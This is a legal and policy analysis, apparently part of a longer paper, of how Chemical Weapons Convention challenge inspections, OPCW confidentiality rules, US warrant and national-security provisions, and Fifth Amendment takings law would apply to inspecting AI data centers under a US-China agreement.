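Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure. The accusing country sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The request describes the suspected violation and names an observer the country wants to send with the inspectors. The country can withhold the exact location at first.

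The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection difficult to stop. Under *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the article that creates the right to such an inspection, the Council can block one only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accusing and accused states cannot take part in the decision. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues instead requires its council to approve each inspection by consensus.

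| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the request | The Council loses its chance to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before the inspectors reach their point of entry | The inspected state must know the location |
| 12 hours after they reach it | The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state must accept the requested boundary of the site or propose another |
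| 36 hours after | The inspectors must be at the boundary, where they take over the watch on the exits |
| 108 hours after | The state must give access inside the boundary |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors must finish, unless the state agrees to more time |

The 108 hours allow 36 for reaching the site and 72 for negotiating its boundary. If the two sides cannot agree, the inspected state's proposed boundary becomes final, but it must include the whole area that the accuser requested. Access is much faster at most declared sites, where inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours and the pre-entry briefing can last at most three. They should therefore be inside within about 27 hours.

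*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection. According to the report, the US Defense Department believed an inspected state had an absolute right to delay access for 108 hours. Others disagreed, and their reading is better because the treaty requires access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours as the outer limit.

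Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, an American company has only four hours after receiving notice to answer the request for consent. If it does not consent, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. Tucker adds that if a site has two or three owners and all of them refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each. At a data center, that could mean separate warrants for the landlord, the cloud provider and the AI developer.

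These deadlines would be too long for AI. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours before entry, the operator of a hidden cluster could have five days' warning, enough time to stop a training run and delete its logs. Monitoring the exits would not prevent this. Inspectors may log and photograph departing vehicles and inspect trucks, but Part X has no rule about network cables, so model weights could still leave by fiber-optic line. An AI agreement would need a duty to preserve logs, as well as a record of outgoing network traffic from the moment the host government learned the location.

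The 84-hour limit would cause less trouble, at least for counting servers. The suspected warehouse in Texas would hold about 2,500, so a team working around the clock would have to check about 30 an hour. Reading months of workload logs in the same time would be much harder. Chemical inspectors face a similar limit. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyze at most about seven samples during a challenge inspection.

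### The constitutional clause

Paragraph 41 of Part X matters most to an American owner. It requires the inspected state to give "the greatest degree of access" it can, taking into account any constitutional duties it has regarding property rights or searches and seizures. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide another way to resolve the concern that prompted the inspection.

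The Justice Department was therefore only partly right in 1996 that a refusal on Fourth Amendment grounds would leave the United States in "full compliance" with the treaty. The department quoted the words about constitutional obligations but omitted both the duty to allow the greatest degree of access and paragraph 42. The United States may refuse access that the Constitution prohibits, but it must still do everything else it lawfully can.

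Suppose a judge refuses a warrant for the Texas warehouse. US officials could ask the owner to allow a shorter visit in which two inspectors count the servers and read nothing. They could also let the team watch the building from the public road and, if the law permitted, share electricity and shipping records. The government could reasonably claim to have complied if it did all this, but it would probably be in breach if it sent the inspectors home without offering these alternatives, regardless of the judge's decision.

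The department's argument is even weaker for declared sites. Paragraph 41 mentions constitutional obligations, not ordinary laws, and a country normally cannot use its own statutes to excuse a treaty violation. On the department's reading, the Constitution did not require the criminal-warrant rule that Congress later set for declared plants. If an inspection of a declared plant failed because the government could not show probable cause of a crime, the obstacle would be the Implementation Act, and other countries could fairly object that the United States had chosen to create it.

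American courts would not make the final decision on what the state may withhold. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave, and the Executive Council then considers whether anyone has violated the treaty. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), Trapp, a former OPCW official, describes that judgment as a political process and notes that most substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of the Council's members.

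Paragraph 41 also forbids a state to use the paragraph's protections to conceal a violation. This is hard to enforce when inspectors haven't been inside, because a government hiding a cluster would give the same explanation for refusing access as one constrained by a strict judge. The best evidence for distinguishing them would be the quality of the alternatives they offered.

### Managed access in a data center

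Once inside, inspectors negotiate with the inspected state over what they may see. Part X lists seven measures the state may use to protect confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The table shows how each would work in a data center.

| Measure in Part X | Would it work in a data center? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Yes | Research notes can go, as long as the records that inspectors need stay |
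| Covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment | Partly | A cover can hide a new cooling design but may also hide undeclared cabling |
| Covering computers and electronic systems | Rarely | The inspectors have to identify the chips |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | In offices only | In the server halls, it would remove the evidence |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | With changes | Software could report only whether a job broke the limit |
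| Letting inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random | Yes, for similar server racks | A large training run would occupy many of them |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas | Yes, for sensitive records | Fewer people would learn the secrets, but nobody could check that inspector's work |

**Logging off.** Logging off a chemist's computer can protect a valuable formula and still let inspectors examine the reactor and test the waste. But a rack of AI servers looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or doing nothing. Logging off the staff would hide a training run from inspectors without stopping it, since the run continues without anyone at a keyboard.

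The treaty partly addresses this problem. If the inspected state covers or closes something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item is unconnected to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway, but neither would reveal what a chip is computing. An AI agreement would therefore have to let staff log off their own workstations while guaranteeing inspectors a fixed set of readings from the servers.

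In the workshop's imaginary inspection, the host government let inspectors enter five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. All five were empty. If one room had held the weapons work, the inspectors would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the hosts refused to open it because it was not among the chosen rooms.

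Several participants thought this misused the method, which works best when the rooms look alike and serve the same purpose, as storage bunkers do. They would have let the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing rooms.

Server racks are more like bunkers than laboratories, in that a site may have many similar units that inspectors could sample. If a forbidden training run occupied 100 of a site's 500 racks, inspectors who picked 20 at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of missing it completely. Random sampling would fail against a small cluster in one locked room, and it would help only if inspectors could learn what the chosen racks had been used for.

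The OPCW's analytical equipment can run "blinding" software that hides part of each result. At the strictest of its five settings, the machine reports only whether a chemical from Schedule 1, the most dangerous category, is present. The workshop found that the chemist then cannot tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working properly. The software also misses chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists.

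A program that searched workload logs and reported only "within the limit" or "over the limit" would protect a developer's research plans, but it would have the same weaknesses. Inspectors would have to trust the program and the logs, and the program could miss a prohibited method it wasn't programmed to detect. For chemicals, the workshop suggested turning the blinding off and doing the whole analysis in front of the inspected side. This could also work for logs if the inspectors used a computer that never left the site.

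A single specialist on the inspection team could read a sensitive file and tell the others only whether it supported the accusation, but that person would need unusual skills. In 2002, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own knowledge allowed. Yet the U.S. Code requires a warrant for a challenge inspection to specify which computers the inspectors may examine or seize.

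The accuser's observer creates a separate risk. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or inspected country, but the observer can be a citizen of the accusing country and may communicate with its embassy throughout the inspection. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of secrets to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something. The inspected state can refuse an observer, but the final report will record the refusal. The rules on inspectors and observers would be harder to apply under a US-China agreement, since the inspectors would have to come from third countries and any observer might work for a competitor.

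### The President's power to refuse

Section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which goes further than managed access. The section does not require the President to give reasons, allow partial access or offer an alternative. The only limit it states is that the refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons.

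The treaty gives no state such a broad power. Paragraph 41 lets a state take the measures it needs to protect national security, but only "under managed access", which means limiting what inspectors see during a visit. Only the Executive Council can cancel the visit, and only by the three-quarters vote. A complete refusal under section 6727 would therefore be lawful in the United States but very probably a breach of the treaty.

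British experience seems to count against the argument, which the President's lawyers might make, that some sites are too secret for any visitor. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop about trial inspections at government facilities in the United Kingdom, some of which tested ways to protect intelligence information. One of the lessons was that hosts who prepare carefully can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

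A court would probably not stop the President from refusing an inspection under section 6727. An owner spared an inspection has no reason to sue, and an American judge would be unlikely to hear a complaint from the accusing country. Still, review is not expressly barred. Congress barred it when the President objects to an individual inspector, but did not repeat that bar in section 6727.

Copying section 6727 into an AI statute would be a mistake because its national security exception could cover most of the important sites. A President could plausibly say that a visit to almost any leading AI laboratory might threaten national security. A better rule would let the President restrict access to named rooms or systems and would require another way to check each one.

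### How other countries admit inspectors

Few countries make entry as difficult as the United States does. The US Defense Department funded a survey of 19 foreign legal systems, *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues, 1993). It found that most of them treated business inspections as administrative matters that usually needed no judge's warrant, although many required an official's approval. The survey relied on one legal expert per country and a 1992 draft of the treaty, so it is a guide to legal traditions rather than to current law.

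Some of the experts still expected legal problems. The French expert thought that warrantless inspections that infringed privacy would be incompatible with the constitutional right to privacy, and wanted a judicial police officer present. In Turkey, inspectors could enter licensed businesses freely, but an unlicensed business could refuse them entry if they had no official order. Japan had no general warrant requirement, but officials might need one if an inspection could lead to a criminal investigation.

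Australia chose a middle course. Under its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as originally passed, inspectors need either the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant to enter a challenged site. The magistrate only has to be satisfied, on sworn information, that using the inspection powers is "reasonably necessary" to carry out the inspection, so nobody has to show that a crime has probably occurred. To search for evidence of an offense, officials need a different warrant, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the evidence is there.

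The Australian act also protects the occupier in ways that would appeal to an AI company. The occupier can have the accuser's observer excluded from all or part of the site. If another country has doubts but has not requested a challenge inspection, Australia can arrange a joint visit with that country's inspectors, with the occupier's consent.

Congress could easily copy the consensual visits, but copying the magistrate's standard would be legally risky because the Fourth Amendment probably requires more evidence when officials single out an undeclared American site.

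**What China could do with the same exceptions.** The constitutional clause in paragraph 41 is open to every member, but it would not help every member equally. The Chinese expert in the survey reported that inspectors needed no warrant or judicial permission and that courts had no power to block an inspection. If this is still broadly true, China could not easily claim that its constitution kept inspectors out. (The expert was describing state-owned and collectively owned enterprises in particular, and many of China's AI developers are private companies.)

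If China passed a law that made entry harder, the United States could ask to see the constitutional rule behind it and the court decision that applied it. The United States would provide both when refusing entry under paragraph 41, which makes the exception hard to imitate.

Any government can copy a national security exception by declaring a building sensitive, and outsiders cannot check the claim. If the United States kept a power like the one in section 6727 in an AI agreement, China could use the same power to shield its most advanced laboratories, which American officials would most want to see. The United States would therefore lose more from a security exception than from a warrant requirement.

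### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The public record shows no request for a challenge inspection in almost 30 years of the treaty. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

One explanation for the absence of challenge inspections is that the threat of one has been enough. The treaty's drafters meant them as a safety net that would deter secret production, and a perfect deterrent would never need to be used. The war in Syria is strong evidence against this explanation, because chemical attacks continued there after the country joined the treaty in 2013. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection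 after the April 2018 attack on Douma. Instead, they launched airstrikes a week later.

Another explanation is that countries had gentler options. According to Trapp, the OPCW treated many failures to meet administrative requirements as deficiencies it could help fix, and avoided calling them non-compliance so as not to create political hostility. This kept minor problems from escalating, but it does not explain why nobody requested a challenge inspection over the serious accusations, although the OPCW did send special fact-finding missions to Syria.

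The workshop's experts put more weight on the risks to the accuser. A request invites a retaliatory one and may expose intelligence sources. It can also fail publicly, as it did in the imaginary inspection, where the team found nothing conclusive and the accused government called the request abusive and demanded compensation. Disuse has increased the risks, because the first request after so many years without one would itself be a diplomatic event.

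Money is a smaller factor. The OPCW's budget had no separate line for challenge inspections in 2002, so each one would have taken funds from routine visits. Budget pressure is greater now. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organization was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. But a shortage in 2026 cannot explain what happened in the decades before it.

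The consequences for the accuser best explain the record, and they would be more serious under a US-China agreement, because each side would know who had accused it and could respond within days. The workshop's participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the chemical treaty. An AI agreement could go further and require each country to request a few every year, so that a request would no longer amount to an accusation.

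That would make the American warrant problem worse, because a request made to fill a quota gives a judge no reason to suspect anyone. Congress could treat these visits as routine inspections conducted under administrative warrants. The inspectorate would then have to choose the sites neutrally, perhaps by drawing lots among all undeclared buildings that use more than 10 megawatts.

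## Keeping trade secrets safe with an international inspectorate

Shielding items during a visit limits what inspectors learn, but they will still learn something, and the company must rely on the inspectorate to keep it secret. The CWC has detailed confidentiality rules, and the United States added penalties for leaks. As far as the public record shows, these have protected chemical companies well. They would probably also protect an AI company's chip counts and workload records, but not its model weights or training methods, because penalties can't make those secret again once they have been copied.

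### What inspectors may collect and keep

The treaty's main rules on secrecy are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they learn by accident, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. In a report on a data center, inspectors might therefore state that they counted 20,112 chips and matched the serial numbers to the register, without describing how the company had connected the chips.

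The OPCW treats information as confidential if the country it concerns says so, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could cause damage. Its confidentiality policy, amended several times, sorts this information into three levels (OPCW, 2017). The table lists the levels with their likely equivalents for AI.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples from chemical inspections | Likely AI equivalents |
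|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | General reports on verification | Summaries of inspections across many sites |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and unpublished facts about production | Chip counts and cluster layouts |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Site photographs, process data and customer lists | Workload logs, source code and model weights |

The annex's most useful rule for AI is probably that the most sensitive records can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them only during a visit. Another rule requires staff to store information, where possible, in a form that does not identify the plant. This would do little for the largest data centers, which anyone in the industry could recognize by their power capacity.

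OPCW employees may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before the organization clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids former staff to disclose secrets, and that duty has no time limit.

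The OPCW routinely gives member states each other's declarations, which they must protect according to their classification. Under a similar AI agreement, China would receive the American register of data centers. The unfiltered sharing in the draft by Scher and colleagues would go much further and remove the annex's main barrier to inspectors' information reaching a rival state.

The annex also gives its rights to governments, not companies, so an American company that wants a higher classification for its data has to persuade US officials to ask for it. An AI statute could let the company choose the classification and require the officials to pass that choice on.

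### What happens after a leak

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality or there is good reason to suspect one. Under the organization's policy, any unauthorized disclosure is a breach, even if it was accidental and did no harm. Staff also violate the rules if they handle information carelessly enough to create a clear risk of a leak.

Current employees face ordinary workplace discipline. The penalties for former employees are weak: a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial benefits such as those from its provident fund. The Director-General can also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them, but only in serious cases where the breach caused damage and that person was responsible.

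A separate body, the Confidentiality Commission, handles disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. It has 20 members, four from each of five world regions. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), only the Director-General or a member state can start a case, so a company needs its government to act for it. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it can only recommend a solution, although two states in a dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision.

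Even if the commission sided with a company, the company could not recover its losses from the OPCW, because the annex says the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff. American law lets the company seek compensation from the US government instead.

### What the United States added

Inspection data could also leak through the US government. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, so a competitor could ask for what officials had learned about a chemical plant. Section 6744 of the U.S. Code exempts confidential business information obtained under the treaty from such requests.

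The exemption has large gaps. Officials must give the information to the OPCW and other member states when the treaty requires it, and to the relevant congressional committees on written request. They must also share it with other federal agencies to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law". Although the Environmental Protection Agency is barred from the inspections, it could receive the results and use them in its own case. AI companies would probably want Congress to close that gap.

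The government must also release any information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. The company normally gets 30 days' notice and a hearing, but officials can release the information over its objections. If inspectors found that a model had dangerous abilities, this rule might let the government warn the public.

Under section 6744, a federal employee who knowingly leaks protected information faces up to five years in prison. The section also applies to OPCW staff, but prosecutors would usually need the Director-General to waive an inspector's immunity first.

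The U.S. Senate tried to force that waiver through Condition 16 of its approval of the treaty. If an OPCW employee deliberately leaks American business secrets and a U.S. company or citizen loses money, the President must tell Congress. The OPCW then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity. If it doesn't, the United States must withhold half of its annual dues until the OPCW waives immunity or the victim is satisfied. A similar rule applies if the Confidentiality Commission is not set up to consider a breach that involves both a country and the OPCW.

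This threat is weaker than it looks because the Senate also capped regular US dues at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. If the United States had withheld half, the OPCW would initially have lost at most $12.5 million a year. The threat works only if the United States normally pays, but its unpaid dues are already the main cause of the OPCW's budget crisis.

Section 6713 of the U.S. Code adds sanctions if the United States has to pay for a leak. The inspector responsible and any foreign company that knowingly helped face at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and bans on U.S. bank loans and controlled exports. A government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, including an end to U.S. arms sales and a ban on landings by its state-owned airlines. The sanctions can end early if the offender fully compensates the United States.

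The visa bans cover more people. They apply to OPCW leakers once the United States has been found liable. They also apply to anyone who traffics in stolen American business information, to senior officers of companies involved in a leak, and to offenders' spouses and minor children.

Most of the sanctions on governments would have little effect on China. The United States stopped selling it weapons after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989 and already restricts its access to advanced chips. Chinese airlines would lose money if they could not land in the United States, but the President can waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons, and might well do so to save an AI agreement.

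### Samples and copied data

*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized Condition 18's ban on analyzing American samples abroad. Inspectors carry their own equipment and will rarely need an outside laboratory, but when they do, its detailed analysis may be crucial to showing whether a country has cheated.

The ban probably doesn't cover data copied from a computer. "Sample" in a chemical weapons law most naturally means a physical substance, although the OPCW's policy treats samples as a form of information. An AI statute would need to mention copied data explicitly.

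A ban on sending data abroad would also have to define what counts as sending. A chemical sample has to physically cross the border, but an analyst in Beijing could log in to a computer in Texas and read a file that never left the building. To be useful, the ban would have to cover remote access as well as copying. It might also need to restrict the notes inspectors take home, since a few lines of code or settings can reveal a method.

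Such a ban would make the inspectors less independent. They would have to analyze workload logs in a room on US soil, perhaps on equipment that American officials had checked, and their own government might suspect tampering. China would almost certainly demand the same rule, so American inspectors could not bring Chinese data home either. This loss of independence is acceptable for workload logs, because the inspectors can do most of the analysis on site. They could also take home a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that reveals nothing about the file's contents but would let them check whether anyone later altered it.

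### The record so far

The OPCW's best-known confidentiality breach involved an internal engineering assessment, not trade secrets. The assessment, which appeared online in May 2019, conflicted with the official findings of the OPCW's 2018 investigation into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors had deliberately broken confidentiality rules. Supporters of Russia and Syria praised them as whistleblowers.

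One inspector recruited university professors to help with his assessment after his team leader told him not to contact outsiders. He gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public material, but investigators later found documents on it that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The other inspector kept discussing secret parts of the case with staff after he left the organization.

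The OPCW interviewed 29 people but never established who had put the document online. Both men refused to cooperate, and one would not name the people he had given it to. In its report, published nine months after the leak, the OPCW announced more training and a review of the rules, but no punishment for either man.

The case gives AI companies reason to consider inspectors' motives as well as procedures. These inspectors apparently acted because they believed the official findings were wrong, not for money. An inspector who thought an AI developer's models were dangerous might feel the same duty to speak out, and the threat of losing a pension would probably not stop them.

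Outsiders can attack the inspectorate itself. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, and expelled them. The organization now has a special fund for cybersecurity and physical security, according to its *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). An inspectorate that stored secrets from several leading AI developers would be a much more attractive target than the OPCW.

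The Confidentiality Commission held its 27th meeting in October 2025, but no public record appears to show that it has ever decided a dispute. Public records also do not appear to show that any company has lost a trade secret through an OPCW inspection. This is a good track record given how many plants the OPCW has inspected, but it does not prove that no secrets have leaked. A company might never discover how a competitor learned something, and the OPCW shares its full breach reports only with those involved.

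### The failed biological weapons protocol

The drug industry was much less willing than the chemical industry to accept inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared laboratories and plants, and investigations of suspected violations. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not help catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

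The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug companies' trade association, had opposed routine visits. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that produces a medicine efficiently, and a thief needs only a few living cells to grow an unlimited supply. Inspectors could also learn a lot by seeing the equipment and its settings. Drug plants already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, but those inspectors were American officials bound by American law.

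Supporters of the protocol thought the industry exaggerated the danger. Britain and other countries had run trial visits and reported that sites could protect their secrets. The draft let the host country decide how much access to give during a random visit. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defense laboratory, argued in August 2001 that the American objections did not stand up to scrutiny.

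Critics suspected that the government had secrets of its own to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biological defense projects. In one, the government built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial parts to see how easily someone else could build one. International visitors might have asked awkward questions about such work. The Bush administration was also skeptical of arms control treaties and was preparing to leave the treaty that limited missile defenses.

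These other motives probably mattered more in the final decision. If trade secrets had been the main problem, the United States could have proposed stronger protections for companies, but Mahley said no redrafting would make the text acceptable. The industry had more influence earlier, when American negotiators pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits.

An AI agreement could face the same combination of objections. Developers would reasonably worry about theft of their weights, which, like bacteria, are easy to copy. Officials who wanted to hide military or intelligence work could then cite the developers' concerns instead of their own. One way to tell these motives apart would be to ask the companies which protections they would accept. If the government still refused an agreement that included those protections, it would have some other reason for objecting.

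### How well the annex would protect AI secrets

The annex works best for information that inspectors must write down to use and that is worth little without the rest of the plant.

| Secret | How it might leak | How well the annex would protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and building layouts | Reports and declarations | Fairly well, though other governments would see the declarations |
| Workload logs | Copied files | Fairly well, if the files stay on site |
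| Weak points in security | Inspectors' observations | Poorly, but the company can repair them |
| Training methods | Inspectors' memories | Poorly |
| Model weights | One complete copy | Poorly |

Someone who copies an AI model's weights gets the whole product, whereas a chemical inspector who steals a sample gets only a small amount, and a competitor still has to work out how to make more. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

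Developers may run thousands of experiments to find a better mix of training data, yet an inspector could remember the result as a few percentages. The OPCW policy recognizes that people can acquire information just by being present at a site, but the annex can only forbid inspectors to record or repeat it. If a competitor started using the same mix a year later, it could plausibly say that its own researchers had discovered it.

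Inspectors could also take trade secrets to their next employer. The OPCW limits how long most of its staff can serve, and many return to industry or government work. A secrecy agreement would not stop a former AI inspector from joining a developer and steering it away from experiments that a rival had already found useless. An AI agreement could forbid inspectors to work for any developer for two or three years after they leave, but the inspectorate would then have to pay them enough to accept this.

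The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps an accuser's citizens off the inspection team, but in an agreement between just the United States and China, each side might insist on sending its own people. A Chinese engineer who inspected an American laboratory would go home to a government with a strong interest in what she had seen. The confidentiality annex would forbid her to tell it anything, but the United States would have little means of checking whether she complied. If she broke the rule, American prosecutors probably could not reach her, because the two countries have no extradition treaty.

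AI companies' trade secrets are already at some risk of theft without inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, which means none could reliably stop criminal groups or dishonest employees, let alone a leading state. A company with security that weak adds little risk by admitting a few supervised visitors, but inspections add more risk as its other defenses improve.

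### The dispute over distillation

A 2026 dispute between the United States and China over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows how valuable these secrets are. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

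In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is indeed common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

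If the American account is right, Chinese companies have gained a great deal from outputs alone, which any customer can buy. With the weights, they could produce as many outputs as they could pay to compute, and the American developer could not cut them off or know what they were doing. They could also modify the model directly. An American company would have strong grounds to refuse any inspection that exposed its weights to a Chinese expert.

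The dispute also supports a weaker argument for inspections. If rivals can already learn so much from a public model, an inspector who sees chip counts and training dates adds little to what those rivals know. This argument does not apply to models a company has never released, since outsiders cannot buy their outputs.

Before an AI agreement takes effect, the United States and China would have to settle what inspectors may do with what they learn. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members use inspection data only for the treaty's purposes. An AI agreement could add that nobody may use outputs from an inspection test to train a model, whatever the rules for ordinary customers. China could accept this ban without conceding that distillation is wrong.

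### Whether a later penalty can repair the loss

Penalties can discourage leaks only if inspectors expect to be caught. Theft of an AI model is harder to detect than theft of a drug, which eventually appears in a pharmacy where the owner can analyze it. A stolen model can run inside a closed building for years, or its new owner can retrain it until it no longer looks like the original. A government buyer can also offer an inspector far more than the provident fund money the OPCW could take away.

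Penalties would come too late to help the company much. Condition 16 cuts off dues only after the President has found persuasive evidence of the leak and the OPCW has then had 270 days to respond. Individual inspectors face sanctions only after the United States has been held liable. Developers often replace their best models within a year, so by the time a penalty applied, the secret might have lost most of its commercial value and the rival would already have benefited from it.

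That short commercial life also limits the loss, because a company can recover by releasing a better model. But stolen weights can cause more than commercial harm, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards against misuse and pass the model on, and a fine or prison sentence would not recover every copy.

The two governments could speed up payment by depositing money in advance with a neutral bank, which would pay a company as soon as an agreed panel found that an inspector had leaked its secrets. This would be better than waiting for sanctions, and it would give both governments a reason to choose honest inspectors. The company would still have lost its secret, however, and the panel would have to trace the leak before the bank could pay.

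Penalties for leaks are a reasonable safeguard for chip counts, building plans and most logs, because leaking them does limited damage. The agreement should prevent inspectors from getting a copy of the weights. Training methods fall in between, because inspectors may need to know something about how a company trained a model. The safest course is to let only one or two inspectors, approved by both governments, read those records and report their conclusion.

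## Whether disclosure to inspectors is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. Showing a secret to inspectors who keep it confidential is probably not a taking. It could become one if the government promised confidentiality and then published the secret or let a competitor use it. The chemical weapons law may also require the US government to pay when an international inspector leaks a secret. But a right to payment does not usually let a company stop an inspection.

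### When a trade secret counts as property

A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep other people from using it. Unlike a patent, it loses all legal protection once it is public. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies depend heavily on secrecy. Model weights come from a mathematical process rather than a human author, so copyright probably does not cover them, and many improvements in data and training are too hard to define for a patent.

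The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research on its safety. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on such research, objected when Congress let the agency publish some of the data and use one company's data to assess a competitor's product. The Supreme Court held that the data were property to the extent that state law protected them as trade secrets.

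Whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before October 1972**, the pesticide law said nothing about confidentiality. The Court found no taking, partly because companies in such a heavily regulated industry should have known that the government might later favor disclosure.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking.
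- **After September 1978**, the law told companies how the agency would use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell its pesticide, had accepted those terms.

An AI agreement with strong confidentiality rules would therefore give companies a stronger takings claim if the government later broke those rules. Musser suggests that regulators could reduce this risk by not promising permanent secrecy when a company submits information to get a license. This approach would be a poor choice for international inspections, because companies would have more reason to refuse entry and the inspectorate would need confidentiality rules anyway.

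*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a court may find a taking even without such a promise. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might improve public health. The First Circuit struck down the requirement, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publishing a trade secret destroys all its value, so it is automatically a taking. The other applied the Supreme Court's usual test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), which considers the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

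Both cases concerned publication or use by competitors. An inspector who reads a training record, keeps it secret and does nothing else with it leaves the company with nearly all of its property. The draft by Scher and colleagues is riskier for the US government, because the US and Chinese governments would receive everything inspectors learned. If US law required that transfer and Chinese developers then used an American company's methods, the company could make a serious takings claim.

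### Whether entry itself is a taking

A company might also argue that the government takes its property simply by forcing it to admit inspectors. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that this was a taking in itself, however small the economic harm, because the state had appropriated the owners' right to exclude people from their land.

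The Court said its ruling would not threaten ordinary government inspections. Property owners have never had a right to exclude officials making a reasonable search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law is not a taking. The government may also require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, if the access is related to the benefit and proportionate to the risk.

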